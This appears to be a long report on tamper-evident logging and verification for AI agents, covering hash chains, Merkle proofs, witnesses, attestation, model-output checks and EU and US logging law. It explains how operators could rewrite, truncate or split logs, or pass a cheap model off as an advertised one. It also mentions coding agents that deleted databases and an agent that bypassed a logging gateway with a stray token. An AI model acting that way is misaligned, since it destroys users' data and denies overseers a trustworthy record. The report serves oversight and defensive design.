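The operator can create a *digital signature* for the latest fingerprint with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A hosting company or an intruder without the private key can then no longer recompute the chain unnoticed, but the operator still can, as can an intruder who steals the key.

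Schneier and Kelsey dealt with the stolen key by changing it after every entry. They published the method again in a journal as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The logging machine starts with a secret *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it computes a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short code that only a holder of the current secret can produce. Then it replaces the secret with a hash of itself and erases the old one. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

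*z*ᵢ = MAC(*A*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ)

*A*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*A*ᵢ)

An intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds *A*₁₀₀₁ on the machine. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't work out the earlier secrets or forge codes for the first thousand entries. The trusted machine can compute every secret from *A*₀ and check the whole log. Entries written after the break-in aren't protected, because the intruder controls what the machine logs.

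This helps an honest operator whose computer an attacker has broken into. It is much less useful to an outsider who suspects the operator, because an operator that secretly kept *A*₀ can regenerate every later secret and rewrite the log from the beginning.

The method has a gap even against intruders. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik describe a *truncation attack*, in which the intruder deletes the newest entries, the ones most likely to show the break-in. The shortened log still has correct codes, and the trusted machine has no record of how many entries to expect. To prevent this, Ma and Tsudik combine all the codes into one running code and erase the individual ones. An intruder who never saw the running code for entry 990 can't cut the log back to that point.

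An outside timestamp also limits the operator. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), the client sends a hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The service never receives the document, but it could still collude with a client and sign a false date. To prevent this, each certificate includes data from the one before. The service then can't insert a back-dated certificate, because other clients already hold the certificates from around that date. A forger would have to fabricate a whole chain of certificates, too long for a sceptic to check by contacting one client after another.

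Haber and Stornetta also propose a version with no central service, in which the document's hash determines which users have to sign. If half of all users were dishonest and each timestamp needed 40 signatures, a forger would have to try about a trillion hashes, on average, to get 40 dishonest signers.

If an operator has the latest fingerprint of its log timestamped every day, it can't rewrite last month's entries and pass them off as last month's log. But Haber and Stornetta treat a timestamp only as evidence that nobody back-dated the document. It doesn't show that the document is true or that it is the only version. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log, have both timestamped each day, and later produce whichever one helps its side of a dispute.

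### A million entries and twenty hashes

Proving that one entry belongs to a hash chain takes a lot of data, because the operator has to supply a hash for every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that the proof for a random entry in a log of 80 million entries would take about 800 MB, compared with 3 KB in their design, which uses a Merkle tree.

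To build the tree, the software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash, the *root*, is left. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20) needs 20 rounds of pairing. To show an auditor who holds the root that entry 700,000 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and the 20 hashes it was combined with, one for each round. The auditor repeats the 20 calculations and compares the result with the root. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so this *inclusion proof* takes 640 bytes. A chain would need hashes for the 348,576 later entries, about 11 MB.

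A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of a log only adds entries to an older one. Suppose the log had 524,288 entries on 15 March, when the auditor saved its root, and has 1,048,576 on 31 March. Entry 200,000 describes an email to press@example.net. On 20 March, the operator changes the recipient to the firm's outside lawyer and rebuilds the tree so that its hashes match the altered entry.

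On 31 March the auditor asks for a consistency proof. The older log fills exactly the left half of the new tree, so the new root ought to be:

*R*new = H(*R*old ‖ *R*right)

The operator supplies *R*right, the hash of the newer half, and the auditor combines it with the *R*old saved on 15 March. The result doesn't match the operator's new root, because the edit changed the hash of the left half. To pass this check, the operator would have to find a false *R*right that produces the published root, which no known computer could do. The proof here is a single 32-byte hash. Other log sizes need more hashes, but for a log this big the number stays around 20.

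Suppose the operator leaves old entries alone, but on 25 March the agent emails a document to a stranger and the harness never logs it. The next event takes the number that the email would have had. Inclusion proofs pass for every entry, the log of 31 March is consistent with that of 15 March, and the signatures and timestamps are valid. These checks compare the log only with itself, so they can't detect an email that was never in it. A false entry also passes them, as in the experiment where aider's own hash chain verified on every falsified run.

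Crosby and Wallach stress that a tamper-evident log works only if somebody checks it. If an operator knows that nobody will ask for a proof about a particular root hash, it can tamper with the entries under that root. Their design therefore requires the parties who submit entries to send each new root to outside auditors immediately, and it assumes that at least one auditor is honest.

Their design also helps with the privacy problem of keeping logs for years, because a log's keeper can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. A vendor with a 30-day limit could then show that it had applied the limit evenly and left no unexplained gap around the date of an incident.

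### Short logs, double logs and witnesses

The methods described so far can miss two kinds of cheating if the auditor has no root from the right moment. An operator can cut the newest thousand entries from a log of 1,048,576 and present the rest as the whole log. An operator can also keep two logs, showing the regulator one that omits the email to the press and the client one that includes it. Both logs are internally consistent and have genuine signatures. Cryptographers call showing different logs to different people *equivocation* or a *split view*.

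To expose both, the operator regularly sends a *checkpoint*, usually the number of entries and the root, to outside parties called *witnesses*. If a witness holds a checkpoint for 1,048,576 entries, the operator can't present a shorter log as complete. The operator can still drop entries added since the last checkpoint, so the interval between checkpoints determines how much it could hide.

To prevent a split view, the witness must not only store each new checkpoint but also request a proof that it is consistent with the last one it signed, and refuse to countersign if the proof fails. Readers accept only countersigned checkpoints. The regulator and the client then can't both receive valid checkpoints for conflicting logs, unless a witness is dishonest or they rely on different witnesses who never compare checkpoints.

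Using several witnesses reduces dependence on any one of them. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so an operator would need three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting logs accepted. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough.

Witnessing takes few resources because a witness never needs the log's entries. A witness that stored a 100-byte checkpoint every minute would collect about 53 MB a year. Because it works without the entries, it can't verify what they say.

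Special hardware can help make records tamper-evident. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log of agents' actions kept at the operating-system level, cites an earlier design in which a small trusted component holds an append-only memory. That design lets a group of computers keep working correctly when up to half of them are faulty, instead of a third, but reduces performance by about 4%.

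### Certificate Transparency and what doesn't carry over

The largest system of this kind, *Certificate Transparency*, dates from 2013 and logs website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it uses a *certificate* to check that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these, and in 2011 an intruder used one of them, DigiNotar, to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public Merkle tree logs, where a site's owner can look for any it didn't request.

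The cost of running such a log is in dispute. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt put its yearly costs near seven figures, according to MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*. MerkleMap counts 14 to 20 terabytes of new data a year and estimates that $100,000 to $200,000 should cover the databases. Let's Encrypt has since moved to a cheaper design, which worked well in a year-long trial, according to McPherrin (2025) in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*. It set 28 February 2026 as the date for shutting down its older logs (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). An agent log would normally be far smaller, so storage shouldn't be the obstacle.

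Finding independent people to run logs is harder. Valsorda, who designed the cheaper system, calls the list of operators "uncomfortably short", even though almost every internet user depends on this infrastructure. The draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) proposes a larger role for outsiders, who would check and countersign each authority's log. Some would also keep a full copy.

Certificate Transparency also has an advantage that agent logs lack. The main browsers reject most new certificates that don't come with signed promises that they will be logged, so a certificate authority gains little by leaving one out. An agent's email, by contrast, arrives whether or not anyone logged it. An operator could set its mail gateway to refuse any message without proof of a log entry. This would do more to keep the log complete than a better hash function would, but only for mail that goes through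 that gateway.

### Systems for other kinds of record

The IETF generalised Certificate Transparency in a 2026 standard usually known as SCITT. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, an *issuer* signs a statement and submits it to a *transparency service*. The service checks the signature and its own published admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only record, and returns a signed receipt that anyone can check offline. If the material is large or confidential, the issuer can register a hash of it instead. The issuer can also register the same statement with several services, so that nobody has to rely on just one.

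The standard's examples come from software supply chains, though drafts already adapt it to AI agents. Birkholz and colleagues note that registration proves who issued a statement but not that it is true, and that an issuer can register some statements and withhold others. They advise people not to accept a statement without a receipt, the same rule browsers follow. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the programming interface that would let different companies' services work together, was still a draft in May 2026.

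Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, is built for agents from the start. For each tool call, it records what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved the call, what was executed and what changed. It also records the documents, code and delegation behind the call. It deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. The recorder chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for every hundred, and links each tree's root *M*ₜ to the previous result:

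*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

It then posts *R*ₜ to a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions and counted how often each layer revealed the tampering.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
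| Showing a second log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed tampering twice, both times at the last entry. The Merkle tree detected tampering there only because the test kept the hashes from when each batch was sealed. An operator who could rebuild those hashes could tamper with the records undetected unless someone outside had a copy of the original hashes.

The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a tool call takes. About one event in a hundred took up to 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. Each event needed 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. These figures come mostly from artificial workloads on one computer, with a check on 38 events from real coding runs.

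A simpler tool, halo-record, is an open-source Python package that a vendor puts inside its own agent. It writes a hash-chained line for each action and stores a hash and a redacted summary of the action's arguments. Its witness receives only the number of records and the latest hash. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the package's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the work by running a witness service, and that most of the package's adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

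The project's documentation separates integrity from completeness, but it overstates what the witness can do by presenting it as the way to prove completeness. A witness can reveal that a vendor deleted Tuesday's records after a checkpoint, but if the vendor had switched the recorder off on Tuesday, the witness would just receive a lower count. The tool's "completeness verdict" therefore covers only deletions.

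### Blockchain or ordinary witness

A public blockchain is a record that many independent computers maintain together, so no single company can quietly change it. Posting a root there serves the same purpose as sending a checkpoint to a witness, and the main difference is that the parties don't have to agree on a witness. If two companies' agents deal with each other and something goes wrong, each company may distrust a witness the other chose. Either company can check a blockchain without arranging anything beforehand, and the root stays there even if the operator goes bankrupt.

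Bindschaedler and colleagues say the blockchain was the only configuration they tested that lets a neutral party verify the log. But they didn't test a timestamping service or an ordinary witness, so their experiment can't show that a blockchain is better than either. They accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that two firms with an agreed auditor may find a transparency log or a timestamping service cheaper and simpler. This seems right, and these two cases probably cover most firms.

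They estimate that posting roots for 100,000 events in batches of a hundred would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more but give an operator or intruder less time to tamper. On the cheaper network, at one event per second, batches of ten would cost $22.95 and leave ten seconds for tampering, while batches of a thousand would cost 23 cents and leave about 17 minutes. These estimates depend on fees and the price of Ethereum, which change constantly.

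A blockchain stores the root but not the log. If the operator loses the entries or won't hand them over, the root shows only that some log existed. The operator also has to publish in advance which blockchain account it uses, or it could post roots for two different logs from two accounts and later admit to only one. Someone has to watch for late postings, because an operator can delay posting a root while it decides what to include in the batch.

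*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes another design that uses a blockchain. The design has the suitably narrow aim of letting investigators check a record against its earlier hash to see whether it has changed.

### Attestation: which software wrote the entry

All of these methods start working once an entry exists. To address fabrication before that point, an outsider needs evidence that the program writing the log was the one it was supposed to be. Some processors can provide this through *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running. It works roughly as follows:

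1. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called a *measurement*, and stores it where the software can't change it.
2. An outsider sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the number and the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of a published version of the software.

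The software can also create a key pair for signing log entries and include the public key in the signed statement. As long as the private key never left the protected memory, any entry with a valid signature from it came from the measured software.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation for the gateway that carries an agent's tool calls, though they haven't built this. An outsider could then check that the gateway was running a known version, and wouldn't have to take the operator's word that the recorder was switched on. But an agent could still bypass the gateway if it had another way to act, such as the PocketOS agent's stray token.

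Running a language model inside protected hardware slows it modestly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) found that throughput fell by less than 10% and delays grew by less than 20% on Intel processors. On Nvidia's H100 chips, throughput fell by 4% to 8%.

Attestation identifies a program but reveals little about how it will behave. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the credentials some cloud systems give to running programs prove that a trusted process is at the other end, but not what it will do next. This gap is wide for an agent because a malicious document can redirect it without changing any measured code.

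### Checking which model produced an output

A provider could advertise one model and serve a cheaper one, or a compressed version of the advertised one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Llama models with those of the original models and found detectable differences in 11. The test needs many samples and assesses a service as a whole, so it can't establish whether a named model wrote a particular disputed answer. There are three main ways to establish that.

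In **recomputation**, the checker runs the same model on the same input and compares the results. This takes less computing time than generating the original answer, because the checker already has the answer and can process all of its words at once instead of one by one. But the results often differ even when the record is accurate, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order in which they add them depends on what else the server is doing. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. With rewritten software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test the repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that had taken 26.

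*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tolerates the rounding instead of removing it. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, and the checker measures how far each token (a word or part of a word) departs from what the reference model would have chosen. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The checker needs the model itself, so someone other than the provider would need access to a closed model to check it.

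A provider can save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations while generating an answer. A checker with the model can later recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the saved one. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) describes a method that uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for saving the internal values directly. A 1,000-token answer would add about 8 KB to the log. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

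A dishonest provider could evade the fingerprint check by writing the answer with a cheap model, then passing the finished text through the advertised model to get a genuine fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Checking the choice of each word, as Karvonen and colleagues do, should make this much harder, so the two checks work better together.

**Cryptographic proofs.** The provider publishes a hash-like commitment to its model and attaches to each output a mathematical proof that the model produced it from the given input. The checker doesn't need the model, so this is the only one of the three methods that works for a secret model without a trusted third party. The chance of a false proof passing is negligible, but many systems prove a simplified version of the calculation that uses rounded numbers.

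Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output are still very slow to generate. In 2024, zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof itself was under 200 KB. In 2025, Polyhedra reported that its zkPyTorch system took about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, proving an answer of 1,000 tokens would take nearly 42 hours. Proving has probably become faster since, but it would need to improve by several orders of magnitude to cover everything an agent does in a day. For now, a provider could more realistically save fingerprints for every answer and let an auditor recompute a random sample.

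None of these checks covers what the harness did with the model's reply.

### What still has to be trusted

With an attested harness, a witnessed log and model fingerprints, an outsider can rely less on the operator's word about what happens inside the system, but for most of it must instead trust the chip maker and its ability to keep keys secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, extracted signing keys from Intel's protected hardware, and forged attestations that passed verification. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is less of a concern for an operator worried about remote intruders than for someone in a dispute with an operator that owns its machines. Attestation is better evidence when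 a third party with no stake in the dispute houses the hardware.

An outsider also has to trust the measured code. A matching measurement shows that the operator ran the published program, but someone still has to read that program to find out what it does. SWE-agent's logs had gaps because of how its developers wrote it, so on attested hardware the measurement would have been correct and the logs would still have been missing the same calls.

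The inputs are the hardest to secure because they come from outside the protected hardware. For example, the malicious postmark-mcp package reported success without disclosing that it had sent a blind copy of the email. An attested harness would have logged that report exactly as it arrived, a witness would have countersigned the checkpoint, and a perfect proof of the model's output would have shown that the right model processed the report and passed it on, but none of these measures would have revealed the blind copy.

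## Meeting the logging duties in law and standards

Hardly any law requires a firm to seal its log with hashes, lodge checkpoints with a witness or run its recorder on attested hardware. The broadest legal duty to record what an AI system does comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act, and it covers only systems that the Act classifies as *high-risk*. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The duty wouldn't normally apply to agents that email documents or write code, such as the agent in Zhao's example or the coding agents that deleted Lemkin's and PocketOS's databases.

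Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. These are roughly the vendor and the operator. If a supermarket chain uses an agent sold by a software company to rank job applicants, the software company is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and both have duties.

### What the EU AI Act requires

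Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists three purposes for the logs: they should help to detect risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 doesn't specify which events a hiring agent must log for these purposes. One provider might log every ranking together with the application behind it, while another might log only errors and the times a recruiter overruled the agent.

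Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist, have a fixed minimum for what they must log. They must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain, a signature, an outside copy or a recorder that the provider doesn't control. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or outputs. This may lead a provider to protect its logs from intruders, but Article 15 doesn't address a provider that edits its own logs.

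Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the company's control. If the hiring agent runs on the software company's servers, the supermarket chain may have no logs to keep. An investigator may be able to reconcile the logs if both companies hold them, but the Act doesn't require two separate records.

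In *Benavides*, a six-month retention period would have been far too short. The Act requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator could still have a full description of the logging after the logs themselves are gone.

Under Article 21, a provider that receives a reasoned request from a national authority must hand over the documents that show the system complies with the Act and give access to the logs it controls. A rejected job applicant can't use this article and would have to seek the logs through a court, where other rules apply, including the EU's Product Liability Directive in some cases. The authority's better access doesn't give it better evidence than the applicant would have, because the logs contain only what the system recorded.

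Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if somebody has died. It must also investigate, but before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. With an agent, such changes could include updating the model, rewriting its instructions or clearing its memory.

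This rule addresses the kind of risk that arose when the police took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where switching it on could have destroyed the snapshot. But the provider only has to inform the authorities before making a change, and doesn't have to wait for permission. A careful provider would first copy the logs, the configuration and the exact model version.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as ComplexDiscovery explains. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 21 is in the same postponed chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it will probably have little effect before the new dates because it covers only high-risk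 systems, and the rules that define those are in the postponed chapter.

### The two draft standards on logging

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards, and two of them deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one written for the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European standard builds on the international one and maps its requirements to the Act. Companies don't have to follow either. But once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers.

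ISO/IEC 24970 entered its final ballot on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, and such ballots normally last eight weeks. The European draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026 and is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft may not need a formal vote if the vote at the comment stage is positive. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 to allow this for key AI standards.

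Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard released for comment in November 2025, companies must choose which events to log according to risk. They must explain and justify the choice in the technical documentation, along with the accuracy of the timestamps and what the system does if the log runs out of memory. They must also specify the log's data structures. An outsider who obtained this documentation would have a much better chance of finding out what a field like "guardrail_triggered" means.

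The draft has weaker requirements for making the log trustworthy. A company must identify its requirements for protecting integrity, but the general clauses don't impose a method such as a hash chain. The draft lists checking that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering among the things that logging "can include". The recorder may be part of the AI system or an external service, so either the harness or an independent recorder would satisfy the draft. VDE adds that outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed.

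The European draft defines *integrity* as "accuracy and completeness", which is broader than the usual meaning in work on tamper-evident logs. A vendor that cites the standard and promises "log integrity" may therefore mean that nothing is missing, or only that nobody has edited the entries, so a buyer should ask which. The draft's definition of an *event* also includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a recruiter's failure to review a ranking could be an event to log.

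The draft defines *traceability* as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from its own automatic logs, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. But Zhao's corollary on coverage implies that if the provider is under examination and controls the logs, no sound rule that reads only those logs can support the claim that the system never left its intended purpose. The authority would have to trust the provider or find another record.

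The draft's retention rule is stricter than the Act's six-month minimum. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep the logs until somebody could identify the harm and attribute it. This would help with slow failures, such as a hiring agent whose bias shows only after a year of decisions. The draft defines *harm* as injury to people or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these, so a deleted business database would not normally qualify.

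### Two views of Article 12

Critics argue that Article 12 leaves the operator's own record unchecked. Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the developer of a tool for verifying agents' records, argues that people request these logs once they have stopped trusting the company that wrote them. A longer or more detailed log doesn't help, because the reader still can't test it. The post concludes that the Act in effect requires records that a stranger can verify.

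This is a strong criticism of the Act, but it is hard to defend as a reading of the text, which has no such requirement. The developer's tool is also only a partial remedy. It issues a signed, numbered receipt for each action, and a separately written program checks the receipts and reports any missing numbers. As with Kamimura's numbered records, an action that never received a number leaves no gap, so the program cannot detect it.

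Supporters of flexible duties argue first that high-risk systems differ widely. A hiring agent, a medical scanner and a lift controller have few events in common, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft argues that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that what matters can change later. It adds that logging costs money and can slow the system down.

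These are good reasons to let companies choose which events to log, but much weaker reasons to let them choose whether anyone can detect a rewritten log, because a hash chain with outside checkpoints works the same way whatever the entries contain.

It would be harder to require an independent recorder for every high-risk system. When an agent sends an email or moves money, the message or payment usually passes through a system that someone else could run. But a hiring agent may only produce a list of candidates, and the only trace outside the vendor and the employer could be a rejection email that doesn't mention the agent. A law could reasonably require outside checkpoints for all high-risk logs and an independent recorder only where an action crosses into another system.

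### California and New York

The two best-known US state laws on advanced AI have little to do with logs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest of these developers must publish their safety frameworks, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours.

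New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep details of their safety tests for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterwards. Those records describe what a model did before release. Neither law specifies what a company must log while a customer's agent is running, although a developer without logs would struggle to write a useful incident report.

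### Four internet drafts on agent records

Several proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force are more specific about agents than the laws are. Anyone can submit a draft there, and it lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. Three of the four drafts compared here are *individual* drafts, which no working group has adopted. A working group has adopted the fourth, known as AIMS, but none of the four is binding.

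*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log format in which every entry carries a hash of the previous one, and signatures are optional. Entries contain hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text. Each entry must state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. A refusal must be logged before anything runs, because an entry written afterwards can't show that a policy check stopped the action. For high-risk systems, an authorisation entry must come before every action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message.

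A dishonest recorder could still write an entry late and label it "pre-execution". The draft forbids this, but an investigator couldn't detect it from the label alone. In Zhao's example, an investigator could compare an outside timestamp on the entry with the time the mail gateway logged the delivery. If the timestamp is earlier and the clocks agree, the entry was written before the delivery was logged. Sharif recommends outside timestamps only for agents at the two highest of five trust levels.

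The draft also separates *self-recording* from *independent recording*. If a gateway or an outside observer wrote an entry, a field must identify that recorder. If the field is empty, readers should assume that the agent wrote the entry itself. This default is useful, but the field identifies the recording software, not the organisation that runs it. A gateway belonging to the operator would therefore count as separate from the agent, even though the operator could alter its entries.

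*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for signed records that contain the messages, tool calls, results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. An investigator could read these records without having to find the original text elsewhere, but anyone who stole them could read them too. The records are designed to work with SCITT services. The February 2026 version expired on 29 August.

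The same draft compares logging rules from eleven laws and standards. It recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum, because that satisfies the most common threshold. The security standard for payment cards, for example, requires 12 months, with the latest three months of records immediately available. The draft's list of rules that protect logs against tampering includes the payment card standard and the US government's rules for cloud services, but not the AI Act.

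The Verifiable AI Provenance Framework puts the most emphasis on outsiders. Kamimura published a new version in July 2026, which expires on 22 January 2027. The framework lists control by a single party as a weakness of ordinary logs, and suggests that industries adopting it consider regularly publishing the log's root hash somewhere the log's keeper doesn't control. It doesn't define its own record format.

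AIMS (Agent Identity Management System) mainly covers how agents prove who they are and get permission to act. It also requires tamper-evident audit records.

These drafts are not reliable guides to companies' legal duties. Sharif's draft, dated three weeks after the EU amendment came into force, still gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duties. Kamimura says Article 12 requires tamper-evident storage, but it doesn't. Birkholz and colleagues place the authorities' right of access in Article 19, but it is in Article 21.

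### Recorder rules in older fields

Finance, aviation and road transport have had to settle similar questions about records kept by an interested party. The table compares their rules with the AI Act's.

| Rule | Who runs the recorder | Protection against changes | What the record must contain | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider or deployer | No method specified | Events relevant to three broad purposes | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
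| US broker-dealer records | The firm | Unerasable storage, or a full history of changes | Listed types of record, including business messages | Financial regulators |
| Flight recorders | The airline, on a separate device | Crash-proof casing, and official custody after an accident | A fixed list of measurements | Accident investigators |
| Automated driving data | The carmaker designs it into the car | Anti-tampering design | A fixed list of events | Those whom national law allows, through a standard interface |

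Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs the records of *broker-dealers*, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves. For decades, a firm that kept its records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023, firms have had the option of using a system that preserves every change and deletion, including when it was made and, where applicable, who made it.

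The rule also used to require a firm with only electronic records to give a third party access to them, and the third party had to promise regulators that it would hand them over if the firm didn't. The amended rule lets a senior officer of the firm make this promise instead. This is probably cheaper and keeps confidential data safer, but regulators now depend more on the firm.

Unerasable storage preserves only the messages that reach it. In December 2021, the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million because employees had discussed business on their personal phones, by text and WhatsApp, and the firm hadn't kept the messages. The records it did store could all have been intact. An AI agent that acts through a channel that isn't logged creates the same problem, and a regulator may find it harder to notice because there may be no colleague or client with a copy of the messages.

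Aviation relies less on the airline's good faith. The airline owns the flight recorder but doesn't choose the measurements or conduct the official analysis. US rules require new airliners to record at least 88 measurements, such as speed and the position of the controls, and to keep the last 25 hours of data. After an accident, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them, and the board's laboratory reads the data.

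Retention can fail even in aviation. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the incident because nobody switched it off in time. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring a move to 25-hour recorders.

In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*. The device would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why the robot behaved as it did. Winfield and others published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots in 2022, but no general law requires one.

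UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires each such car to have a data storage system that logs when the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The data must survive a serious crash and be readable through a standard interface.

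The regulation would not have covered McGee's Tesla, because the car had a driver-assistance system and was in the United States. A recorder of this kind could have shown the police whether Autopilot was on, without help from a Tesla technician. But it logs only the moments when control changes or something goes wrong, so the plaintiffs would still have needed the snapshot to see what the car had detected and the path it was planning.

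## Reconstructing an incident from several parties' records

No single recorder covers everything, so whoever investigates a serious incident usually has to combine records from several parties. Some of those records disappear within days, and some of the parties have an interest in the result. An investigator can allow for both problems by working in this order:

1. Preserve first. Copy the logs, configuration, messages and the agent's memory before anyone restarts, repairs or cleans the systems, and save a hash of each copy. Ask outside parties to freeze their records the same day. Keep every dated version of the parties' public statements too.
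2. List who wrote each record, which people and programs could have changed it, and until when. Two reports based on the same log count as one source.
3. Align the clocks and convert all times to one time zone.
4. Reconcile the records. Companies rarely share an identifier for each event, so look for a credential, an account name or a file's hash that both sides logged.
5. Mark every period, machine and channel that has no record, and name the party that might be able to fill the gap.
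6. Next to each conclusion, write down which records it rests on and what would overturn it.

Clocks at different companies often disagree, but an exchange of messages limits how large the disagreement can be. Suppose company A's log shows a request leaving at 14:03:10.0 and the reply arriving at 14:03:11.0, while company B's log shows the request arriving at 14:02:40.5 and the reply leaving at 14:02:40.7. The request can't have arrived before it left, so B's clock must be at least 29.5 seconds behind A's. The reply can't have arrived before it left either, so B's clock can be at most 30.3 seconds behind. The investigator can therefore place an event from B's log on A's clock to within 0.8 seconds, if neither clock drifted in between. If two events are closer together than that, the investigator may not be able to tell from the logs which came first.

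### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

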